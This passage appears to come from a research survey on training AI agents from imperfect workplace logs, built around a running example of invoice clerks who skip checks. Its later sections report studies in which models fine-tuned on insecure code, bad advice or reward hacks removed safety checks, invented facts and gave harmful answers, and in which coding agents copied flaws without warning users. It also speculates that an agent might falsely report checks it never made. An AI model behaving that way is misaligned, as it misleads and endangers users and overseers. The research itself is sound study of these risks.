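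In more recent theoretical work, Foster and colleagues showed that training with log-loss can make the gap between the copy's performance and the demonstrator's independent of task length. The log-losses for the separate steps add up to the log-loss for the whole trace, so the model is in effect learning how probable entire traces are. The result requires that the total reward for a task stays on a fixed scale and that the model can represent the demonstrator's policy. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy didn't fall further behind on longer tasks.

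Workplace recordings may not meet the second requirement. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) showed that when the model can't represent the demonstrator, its error can again grow with the length of the task, even if a much better model was available. The model may be unable to represent the demonstrator because the demonstrator used information missing from the model's input, as clerks do when they phone the purchasing department or remember a price.

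How fast errors grow also depends on the type of action. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), errors grow at most polynomially with the length of the task, for example as its square, when the agent chooses from a list, such as words or menu entries. They can grow exponentially when actions are continuous quantities, such as how far to turn a wheel. In one family of problems, the error grows by at least 5% per step up to a limit. Growth of 5% per step multiplies an error by about 130 over 100 steps.

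An imitating agent can match a choice from a list exactly, but it almost always gets a continuous quantity slightly wrong. If its policy is simple and smooth, these errors can compound exponentially, even when the system it controls damps small disturbances. Planning several actions at a time can prevent this, as can training on demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations.

Most office work consists of choices from a list. Mouse movements are continuous, but a click three pixels off still presses the same button, so the error has no effect. Developers can also round continuous actions to a limited set of values. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that the resulting error grows only polynomially if the system is stable and the policy is smooth enough.

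The amount of data also matters. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding error strongly affected robots trained on 100 demonstrations, but only modestly affected those trained on 200 to 1,000. A company's log could easily hold more than 1,000 examples of ordinary invoices, though perhaps not of unusual ones.

Language models can also make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers put wrong answers into a model's record of its earlier work. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Skipped checks might spread through a session in a similar way, but the experiments didn't test that.

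Real failures are also less regular than the formulas imply. If each step independently had a 99% chance of success, an agent would finish 61% of 50-step jobs without an error. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats this calculation as a useful starting point, not an established law. It describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it went badly off course and rarely recovered.

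A clerk's mistakes can be useful training data if the clerk corrects them. When a clerk opens the wrong supplier's record, notices and goes back, the trace shows the agent how to recover. An engineer who deletes every trace containing a mistake also removes these examples of recovery.

Skipping the purchase order, however, never puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, because the log contains 700 examples of what clerks did next. It contains 300 examples of what they did after opening the order. If 4% of those orders didn't match their invoices, the agent has only 12 examples of how to handle a mismatch. Even an agent that does the check every time may therefore mishandle the few invoices that the check is meant to catch.

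## Experiments with demonstrators whose faults are known

A company that trains an agent on its own log has nothing to compare the result with, because it has no reliable record of what its clerks wanted or how often they were wrong. Researchers instead build demonstrators with faults they choose, or recruit people whose skill level they already know, so they can check how much of the fault ends up in the inferred reward function or the trained policy.

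### Inferring the aims of simulated people

Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because real people may not report their aims correctly. They started with a program that plans perfectly. It values each situation by adding the reward for the next step to the value of what follows, always assuming the best available action. They then changed one part of this calculation at a time. For example, stopping the calculation after a few steps made the program short-sighted.

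The first test used 20 small, randomly generated decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. The inference method was given a description of how each problem worked, but not which of 64 reward functions the simulated person had. It used up to 30 of the person's steps to calculate a probability for each reward function.

Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality made inference much worse and did much more harm than the biases themselves did when the method modelled them correctly. Sometimes the Boltzmann model's answer was worse than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the initial probabilities, which means the method had assigned a high probability to a wrong answer.

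In one example, a person on a small grid with two rewards plans only four steps ahead, doesn't notice the distant reward, and walks to the near one. The Boltzmann model assumes the person saw both, so it infers that the near reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. The developer who concludes that Ben cares little about wrong payments makes the same kind of mistake.

A roughly correct assumption about the type of bias could be enough. In one test, the simulated person planned a fixed number of steps ahead, while the method assumed that the person gradually discounted later rewards. The method still worked much better than the Boltzmann model. A developer who suspects that clerks are short-sighted may therefore not need to know the exact form of their short-sightedness.

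### Why mistakes can be informative

Chan and colleagues were surprised to find that some biased people revealed more about their aims than perfect planners did. For example, suppose the invoice check takes 4 minutes and is worth either 5 or 7 minutes. A clerk who always chooses correctly opens every order either way, so the log can't show which value is right. A clerk who follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 skips 27% of the checks if they are worth 5 minutes and 5% if they are worth 7, so the skip rate is evidence of the value.

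The researchers proved that in some problems with a single situation and two actions, perfect behaviour reveals nothing about a person's reward function, while the exact choice probabilities of a Boltzmann person identify it completely.

A similar effect appeared in a driving simulation. The simulated driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much weight they gave to speed, among other things. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever reward function it had. Drivers that planned only three or five steps ahead also merged, unless their reward function gave a lot of weight to speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. From the behavior of the driver that planned three steps ahead, the method gave the true reward function a probability of about 50% (a geometric average). For the driver that planned seven steps ahead, it gave 25%,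 no better than guessing among the four.

In the random problems, all but one type of bias improved inference at some strength, compared with a perfect planner. But the researchers picked the best strength after seeing the results, and extreme strengths often made inference worse.

A developer can learn more about a clerk's aims from the clerk's mistakes only if the developer already knows how the clerk makes them. For example, a 27% skip rate means that the check is worth 5 minutes if β is 1, but about 8 minutes if β is 0.25.

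### Learning the bias from data

A developer could try to learn the bias from the demonstrations instead of assuming one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues did this with a neural network designed to plan in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They trained the network to predict the demonstrator's behaviour, including its faults, from a known reward function. For a new task, they kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward function until the network's output matched what the demonstrator did.

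Because any goal can fit any behaviour, the method needs extra assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that they knew the true reward function for some of the tasks or that the demonstrator was close to optimal. In the second case, they trained the network to plan perfectly, then adjusted it and the reward functions together.

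The experiments tested the method on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator moving around grids with walls, rewards and penalties. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by pursuing the inferred goal.

| What the developer assumed | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann formula | 79.7% |
| Unknown bias, close to optimal | 86.4% |
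| Unknown bias, some true rewards known | 89.5% |

Learning the bias gained 7 to 10 percentage points over the Boltzmann assumption. The version without known rewards needed its initial training on perfect planning. Without that training, the agent earned less than 3% of the maximum.

The network was also an imperfect planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning calculation earned 98% of the maximum, compared with 87% for the network that had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. But that conclusion applies mainly to demonstrators who rarely choose at random. The exact calculation assumed optimal behaviour, so it earned 9% when the demonstrator made ordinary Boltzmann errors, which lowered its average over all 12 demonstrators to 72%.

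A company's tasks with known rewards would be the kinds of work it has audited. The developer could use an audit of paper invoices to measure how far Ben undervalues checks, then correct for the same fault in freight invoices. But this works only if Ben misjudges both kinds of invoice in the same way. Shah and colleagues also used 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, many more than a company is likely to have.

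A simpler approach is to estimate only β from data. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) tested this in simulations and with real people. Overestimating people's reliability could badly damage the inferred reward, partly because a high β makes every slip count as strong evidence of what the person wants. Fitting β to each type of feedback helped even when people had systematic biases.

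### Robots trained by operators of differing skill

Cloning experiments with real people often use robots, because researchers can easily tell whether a robot has finished its task. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues had six people control simulated robot arms remotely. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each person recorded 50 demonstrations per task. The less skilled groups took longer to finish.

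The researchers trained one kind of policy that used only the current situation and another that also remembered earlier steps. The table shows how often each succeeded at placing a can in a bin and fitting a square nut onto a rod.

| Operators | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Nut, no memory | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| Adequate | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
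| Experienced | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |

Memory nearly closed the gap between operators on the easy task, but not on the harder one. It may help because people also act on what they remember, such as a price a clerk saw ten minutes ago.

Adding the inexperienced operators' nut demonstrations to the experienced operators' raised the success rate from 66% to 73% for the policy with memory, but lowered it from 59% to 47% for the policy without memory. So deleting weaker workers' traces doesn't always improve the policy. Quality still mattered, since the policy with memory succeeded 84% of the time when trained on the same number of demonstrations from a single experienced operator.

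The version of a policy that best predicted the operators' actions was often much worse at the task than the best-performing version. A company that picks its invoice agent by how well it predicts clerks' clicks could likewise pass over a version that handles invoices much better.

These results are better evidence about clumsiness than about shortcuts, because operators miss grasps by accident, whereas clerks skip the purchase order on purpose and for a shared reason. The study also didn't compare the policies' error rates with the operators', so it can't show whether training filtered or amplified particular errors.

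### Language models that imitate an algorithm

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *When Greedy Wins*, using a computer program as the demonstrator. The task was a bandit problem, named after slot machines. The player repeatedly picks one of five options with unknown average rewards, and must balance trying uncertain options against repeating the one that has done best so far.

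The demonstrator, an algorithm called UCB, picks the option with the highest value of

Q(a) + C √(ln t / N(a))

Here Q(a) is the option's average payoff so far, N(a) is how many times the algorithm has picked it, t is the total number of picks, and C is a constant, set to 0.5. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It grows slowly while an option goes unused, so UCB eventually tries every option again.

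The researchers trained small language models, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, in two ways. In fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce UCB's calculations and choices. In reinforcement learning, it received a point whenever its choice matched UCB's, with no constraints on its reasoning. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter models' results over 64 games of 300 picks.

| | Picked the best option so far | Picked the truly best option | Never picked the truly best option after pick 150 |
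|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 95.4% | 80.6% | 3 games |
| Fine-tuned model | 95.5% | 81.3% | 4 games |
| Model rewarded for matching | 97.0% | 85.7% | 6 games |

The fine-tuned model was barely greedier than UCB. The model rewarded for matching was somewhat greedier and did better on average, but it gave up on the best option in more games. A difference of three games could easily be chance. The model's written reasoning is better evidence, because 98% of the time it used a different formula:

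Q(a) + C √(ln(N(a) + 1) / N(a))

The model's bonus for an option doesn't grow while that option goes unused. For an option tried once, UCB's bonus is 0.99 after 50 picks in total and 1.19 after 300, while the model's stays at 0.42. The model may therefore never retry an option that gives a low reward the first time.

Rewarding an agent for matching human decisions encourages it to drop rare actions. Suppose clerks open 5% of orders at random as spot checks. An agent that also opens a random 5% matches the clerks on 90.5% of orders, while one that never opens an order matches them on 95%. The reward therefore trains the agent to stop spot-checking altogether, even if nobody lowers the sampling temperature. Training with log-loss would instead teach it the 5% rate.

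A model fine-tuned only on payoffs of 0 or 1 made systematic arithmetic errors when payoffs could be negative. An invoice agent might fail similarly on credit notes if its log contained none.

### Measuring amplification

Image-recognition researchers have measured amplification for longer. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to describe what people in photographs were doing. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training images, but 84% in the model's predictions. Across 212 activities, the model exaggerated the gender imbalance by an average of 5 percentage points on development images, and by 7 points for activities that were already at least 70% one gender.

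The model always output its highest-scoring description, which is similar to always taking the most likely action. Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification by requiring the predictions as a whole to stay close to the training proportions. On test images, this cut average amplification from 4.2 points to 2.5, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed a second model from that study, one that identified objects and people's gender. It labelled 75.6% of images as showing men, although the true figure was 71.2%. When they moved the cutoff for choosing "man" so that the overall share was right, measured amplification fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. Much of the effect had come from the cutoff, which a developer can change without retraining the model.

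They also found that the original measure ignored how often men appeared in the images overall. It treated ovens as associated with men because men appeared in 56% of the images with ovens. But men appeared in 71% of all images, so a larger share of the images of women included ovens. A company could make the same error by comparing counts of skipped checks for regular and new suppliers without considering how many invoices each group sent.

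Zero amplification only means that the model matches its training data, faults included.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, studied when models amplify bias. They inverted some images, more often in one class than the other, so that inversion was an easy but misleading clue to the class. Models amplified the association mainly when inversion was easier to recognise than the class itself. Very small and very large models amplified it more than medium-sized ones. The researchers suggest that small models have to rely on easy clues, while large ones can use them to become more confident. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) gives a mathematical account of how design choices such as model size interact with imbalances and errors in the data.

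In an invoice log, the supplier's name is an easy clue, while a wrong price is hard to spot. An agent might therefore rely on the name even more than the clerks did, and approve a regular supplier's invoice when a clerk would have noticed something odd.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, trained models on the scores that human raters gave to answers in a California science test. The models widened the gap between students still learning English and other students. High-scoring answers from English learners made up less than 1% of the data, so the models learned what a good answer looks like mostly from other students.

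To correct this, Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite strong answers in the style of English learners, and discarded the rewrites that a second model identified as artificial. This reduced the bias about as much as adding real answers did, without reducing overall scoring performance. A company could likewise write extra examples of rare events, such as an order that doesn't match its invoice. But the researchers treated the raters' scores as correct, and a company can't assume its clerks' approvals are correct.

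### Ranking the demonstrations

Several methods try to do better than their demonstrators by not treating all demonstrations as equally good. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2019), requires somebody to rank the traces. It then learns a reward function R that tends to give the better trace in each pair a higher total:

P(B is better than A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

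An agent then learns by trial and error to maximise this reward. If the reward captures what made the better traces better, the agent can do more of it and surpass all of them. In video games and simulated robot tasks, the agent often more than doubled the best demonstration's score. However, most of the demonstrators were partly trained programs, and the agent could practise in a simulator.

In an office, the result would depend on what the ranker compares. Suppose 4% of invoices are wrong and each wrong payment takes up 500 minutes, as in the earlier audit. Skipping the check then takes up 20 minutes on average, while doing it takes 4. But if the ranker compares one skipped check with one completed check, the skip looks better 96% of the time, because the invoice was correct and the clerk saved 4 minutes. A ranking doesn't record how much worse the other 4% were, so T-REX would learn to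 skip.

Ranking batches of 100 invoices would solve this. About 98% of unchecked batches would include at least one wrong payment, which is a bigger loss than the 400 minutes needed to check the whole batch. The company would still need to know which payments were wrong, which the log often doesn't record.

D-REX, from the same group's *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), doesn't need a human ranker. It clones the demonstrator, makes the clone act more and more randomly, and ranks the results on the assumption that more randomness means worse work. Agents trained this way often beat their demonstrators in games and simulated robot tasks.

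That assumption is wrong for the clerk's log. The clone skips 70% of the checks, and making it choose randomly between skipping and checking lowers that share towards 50%. D-REX would therefore rank the traces with more checks as worse, and could learn that checking is bad. If the clerk had skipped only 30% of the checks, randomness would have increased skipping, and D-REX could have learned that skipping is bad. D-REX can remove scattered errors, such as choosing the wrong account, but it would strengthen a shortcut that most traces contain.

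### Estimating each person's skill

ILEED, which Beliaev, Shih and colleagues presented in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), learns a policy and an estimate of each demonstrator's skill at the same time. In simplified form, it assumes that person i acts according to

P(a|s) = ρ π(a|s) + (1 − ρ)/K

Here π is the good policy the method is trying to find, K is the number of available actions, and ρ is the person's skill in that situation, from 0 for random choices to 1 for expert ones. The policy learns more from people with high estimated skill. Because skill can vary by situation, the method can learn to process freight invoices from one clerk and travel invoices from another. It outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 tests, which included chess and demonstrations from the robot study by Mandlekar and colleagues.

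The method doesn't need outcome labels, but it requires a record of which traces came from the same person. Meta's plan to separate recordings from employees' identities could remove that information, unless the company kept a code for each person.

ILEED would also give wrong ratings when demonstrators share a shortcut. In the earlier example, four careless clerks out of ten produce two thirds of the log. The formula can treat checking as correct and the four careless clerks as random, or skipping as correct and the six careful clerks as random. The second explanation fits more of the traces, so ILEED would rate the careless clerks as the experts. Giving each clerk equal weight would reverse the result here, but not in an office where most clerks skip the check.

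### Learning from outcomes instead of cloning

Offline reinforcement learning uses a log that also records rewards, such as whether a payment was correct. It estimates how well each action turned out and favours the better ones, without trying anything new during training. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) showed that it can beat cloning when demonstrations are noisy and only a few decisions matter much. On long tasks, it can do better with noisy data than cloning does with expert data.

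In principle, this method suits the invoice log. If skipping the check adds 20 minutes on average and checking adds 4, the agent should check every time, even though the clerk checked only 30% of the time. Unlike a majority vote, the method can work even when the better action is the less common one.

The robot study's mixed results are a reason for caution. An offline method called BCQ lifted a cube in 91% of attempts when it learned from demonstrations by partly trained programs, compared with 65% for cloning without memory. But on the nut task, with demonstrations from all six people, BCQ succeeded in only 14% of attempts, compared with 53% for cloning.

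Mandlekar and colleagues then made the problem easier. From each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure, in which the robot threw the can outside the bin. The data showed which attempts had succeeded. BCQ still succeeded only 45% of the time, and CQL, a second offline method, succeeded 6% of the time. Cloning succeeded 64% of the time without memory and 70% with it. Only a method that combined memory with estimates of value did better, at 75%.

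Cloning's 64% success rate doesn't show that it filtered out the bad throws. The researchers tested each policy about 40 times during training, with 50 attempts per test, and reported its best result. A policy with a true success rate of 50%, the same as its demonstrations, would reach about 65% in its best test by luck.

These methods date from 2021 or earlier, and the researchers trained their robot policies from scratch, so newer methods or agents based on language models might do better. Missing outcomes would remain a problem even for a perfect learner. If only one in five wrong payments is ever discovered, skipping a check appears to lose an average of 4 minutes, the same time it takes to do one. If fewer are discovered, an agent trained on the recorded outcomes will learn to skip every check.

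## Language models trained on flawed or corner-cutting examples

The robot policies started from nothing, so they could learn little from a clumsy demonstration except how to move clumsily. Before a language model trains on any log, it has already trained on a huge amount of text about careful auditors, tired clerks and embezzlers. It may learn from 700 approvals of unread invoices to approve invoices without reading them. It may also learn to act like a careless employee in general, and then cut corners in unrelated work. Researchers have studied both effects, mostly with computer code, because a program can test code for faults.

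### Repeating the faults in nearby examples

A model can copy faults from the examples in its input, without any further training. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI researchers gave Codex, an early language model for writing code, three solved programming problems followed by a new one. Codex wrote worse code when the three solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

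Codex could do better, since it wrote better code when the examples were correct. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes the result to the training data, where buggy code probably tends to be followed by more buggy code. A model that predicts text well will therefore continue bad code with bad code. Later models had the same weakness. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that a single potential bug in the input cut one model's success rate by more than half.

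In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code leading up to 546 real bugs that programmers had since fixed. On average, 44% of the faulty lines the models wrote were identical to the original bug, and for GPT-4o, 83% were. The models may have memorised the old code, or people and models may be prone to the same mistakes.

Agents from 2026 still copy faults from existing code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed pieces of code from real software projects and asked agents to write them again. Each task came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When it was insecure, the share of attempts that compiled and avoided a known security flaw fell by an average of 35 percentage points across five models, and from 91% to 42%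 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Instructions changed the size of this gap but didn't close it. When the researchers told agents to follow the project's style, the gap ranged from 39 to 55 points, depending on the model. When they warned agents against copying bugs or asked for secure code, the gap ranged from 11 to 32 points. In a second set of tasks, agents given the warning also benefited less from secure examples, so the warning seems to have reduced copying in general.

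The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the flaw. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review the flawed code they had just written, they identified the flaw about 70% of the time. When asked instead to explain the code, in 77% of cases they said they had followed similarly flawed code. But they rarely warned the user without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 12% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

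An invoice agent could behave the same way, even without training on the log, if its input includes past approvals as examples. Any approvals it made without reading the invoice would then be added to the examples for later invoices. Asking the agent to review each approval before it takes effect might catch many of these.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, as a company might do with its traces. In 2025, Jan Betley and other researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about it. When asked questions that had nothing to do with code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

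Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the original experiment's two comparison groups. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests stayed normal. So did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class.

The second comparison matters most for workplace logs. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the faults alone can't explain the wider change. The researchers suggest that a legitimate request gives a reason for the insecure code that doesn't imply malice. Similarly, a model might learn something different from a skipped check if the log records why it was skipped.

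In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 27% to 35% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced this effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping earlier could avoid it.

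Low rates of "misaligned" answers may be weak evidence of misalignment. In *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, models trained on harmless statements of preference gave such answers 4.5% to 5.9% of the time, about as often as some models trained on malicious data.

### Training on cheating

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. A clerk who approves invoices unread to earn a speed bonus does something similar, so research on reward hacking is more relevant to office shortcuts than research on insecure code is.

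In the School of Reward Hacks dataset, the assistant completes low-stakes tasks by gaming the stated criterion for judging its answer (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026, *Homeopathic Learning*). *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on this dataset made it misaligned on unrelated questions, while training on similar tasks without the cheating did not.

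Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got a somewhat different result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated, for example by changing or skipping the tests. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers on their main evaluation, which counts an answer as misaligned if it shows intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. This evaluation is stricter than the one Betley used.

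But the model did become more deceptive. It more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, removed safety checks that got in the way of a goal, and made up facts about events after its training data ended. The reasoning model o3-mini, which learned to cheat through trial and error, also became more likely to do the first two.

For an office agent, false reporting is a more plausible danger than praising Nazis. Suppose many of the clerks' approval notes say "checked against purchase order" when nobody checked. A model trained on these notes learns to write that sentence without opening the order, and it might start reporting other checks it hasn't done. This is a guess, because the experiments involved cheating on code. A company could test for it by comparing the agent's reports with its recorded actions.

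### The internal features behind the effect

Wang and colleagues also investigated why training on a narrow fault changes a model's behavior more broadly. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question got a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on any set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while training on the correct answers didn't. When the researchers asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

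The researchers then compared the model's internal activity before and after training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits this activity into features that each tend to be active for a particular theme. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, artificially strengthened each one, and narrowed the list to ten that strongly affected misalignment.

The most influential feature, labeled the toxic persona, is most active in ordinary text when a morally dubious character is speaking. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Several other features concerned sarcasm. Subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature associated with understatement, in which a narrator plays down something important.

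The proposed explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of characters from their original training text, and some of these characters are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice. Fine-tuning can therefore make the bad advice more likely by strengthening one of these characters, which also strengthens the character's other habits.

A clerk who approves a purchase order without reading it could be dishonest, lazy or well acquainted with the supplier. The first two kinds of clerk would probably cut corners elsewhere, while the third might not. If this explanation is right, two agents could skip reading the purchase order equally often and still handle expense claims very differently, depending on which character their training had strengthened.

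The same features may not explain every case of misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) identified an internal pattern behind misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Suppressing that pattern in a copy of the same model trained on bad medical advice made the copy more misaligned.

### Fine-tuning on ordinary human work

Researchers got nearly all the bad examples so far by asking language models to be wrong. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on things people had written, which is the closest this research comes to training on a workplace log. The faulty sets included 6,000 functions with security flaws from real software and about 5,000 poor answers to maths questions. For comparison, they used secure functions, good maths answers and other ordinary code.

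After 5 to 10 training steps, some models began to give slightly garbled and misaligned answers, whether the training data was good or bad. One model trained on ordinary Python functions gave incoherent answers 8% of the time and misaligned ones 2%. When asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, it suggested putting up a "no trespassing" sign and then urinating on the lawn every morning.

The researchers think this is probably not emergent misalignment. Faulty data produced only slightly more misalignment than good data, and not consistently. The toxic persona was only weakly active. When the researchers excluded models that gave too many incoherent answers, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset.

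They suspect that unfamiliar writing is the cause. When they had GPT-4o make minimal changes to the human answers, many of them almost unnoticeable, models trained on the edited answers were less incoherent and less misaligned. This fits a finding by Vetter and other researchers, reported in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), that phrasing typical of language models seems to help bad data cause wider misalignment.

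These results are fairly reassuring for a company with a log of honest mistakes. However, incoherence appeared so early that the models that passed the filter may not have learned much from the data. The flawed functions also came without the surrounding code, so they showed little sign of negligence. A trace of a clerk approving 40 invoices in two minutes is a much stronger sign of it.

### Repairing a model with correct examples

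Wang and colleagues found that a small amount of good data could reverse emergent misalignment. They took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, even though it had nothing to do with code. They didn't report testing this method on the models trained on human-written data, which seem to have a different problem.

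After the two repairs, the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice. So if a company fine-tunes its invoice agent on general examples of good conduct, the agent might behave well elsewhere but still fail to open the purchase order. To change that habit, the company would probably need traces of clerks opening the order.

A model retrained on good data can also remain misaligned in situations that resemble the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions afterward, but when they asked for answers in a format that looked like code, 0.41% were misaligned, compared with none from a model that had never trained on insecure code. That rate is low, but a test with standard questions alone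 would have missed it.

### How many bad examples it takes

A company can't find every shortcut in its log, so it needs to know how many can remain without making a model misaligned. Wang and colleagues kept the size of the dataset fixed and varied the share of wrong answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but insecure code had to reach 75% to cause even a mild effect. The toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the answers were wrong, a level at which the model gave no misaligned answers. A developer who can inspect a model's internal activity might therefore get an early warning.

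Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also varied the share of wrong answers in GPT-4o's training data. They saw noticeable misalignment for finance, health and legal advice only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and no effect for code. They warn in their conclusion that even 10% bad data makes a model dramatically less safe, but this contradicts their results, which showed insignificant effects from 10% to 25%.

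Which bad examples a model is trained on may matter as much as how many. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of the harmful data led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while a different 5% led to only 20%. So a company can't judge its risk from the share of skipped checks alone. But if skipped checks affect a model roughly as bad advice does, a log in which clerks skip 70% of checks contains more than enough bad examples to cause misalignment.

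Good data can also hide the effect of bad data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When the prompts used a code-like format, the rate was 22% with 20% insecure code and 25% with 90%.

In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

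Clerks' shortcuts cluster in certain situations, such as month end. An agent trained on logs of their invoice work might do well on ordinary days but cut several kinds of corners at month end. Tests should therefore include the conditions in which clerks took shortcuts.

Clarke and colleagues found in November 2026 that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of bad data. Cheating examples alone had little effect on a model, but after the researchers added clean examples without a particular instruction, the model became misaligned when that instruction was present.

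### How bad the examples have to be

The clerk in the invoice log skips a check that usually would have found nothing, sometimes for a good reason. This is very different from Betley's dataset, where an assistant repeatedly gives harmful, deliberately insecure code to users who asked for help and doesn't mention the flaws. Few studies use real work records, and experiments that fine-tune a language model on mild, everyday corner-cutting are hard to find.

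The closest evidence doesn't show that training on mild faults is safe. In OpenAI's experiments, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, although subtle errors can still be dangerous. School of Reward Hacks used low-stakes tasks. Tan and colleagues even produced some misalignment by training models on harmless but unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

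The form of the data matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that recasting requests for advice as coding tasks, or the reverse, greatly reduced misalignment even though the content stayed the same. Raw clicks and keystrokes resemble neither format, so the published misalignment rates may not apply to them. But a company might have a language model turn its traces into written explanations before training. If a language model's phrasing makes the effects of bad data spread further, this step could make the shortcuts more harmful.

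A company could test this on its own log by training three copies of a model. The first would train on traces in which clerks skipped checks, and the second on traces of similar invoices in which clerks opened the order. The third would train on the same traces as the first, with a note in each that a colleague had already confirmed the price. The company would then give all three copies the same new kind of work, such as expense claims. If only the first copy cut corners on it, that copy would probably have learned something about carelessness, rather than just a sequence of clicks.

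### Labelling the fault during training

That third copy resembles inoculation prompting. Developers train the model on examples that include an instruction to show the fault, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to examples of insecure code, reward hacking and unusual tastes. In all three cases, the models were much less misaligned on unrelated questions than models trained without the instruction.

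The researchers think the instruction works by making the bad answer less surprising. Training changes a model more when its predictions are poor, and a model just told to be evil already gives bad answers a higher probability, so it can fit the examples without becoming worse in general. The instruction has to describe the fault. One that mentioned subtle errors in code worked, but a similar one that mentioned only code didn't.

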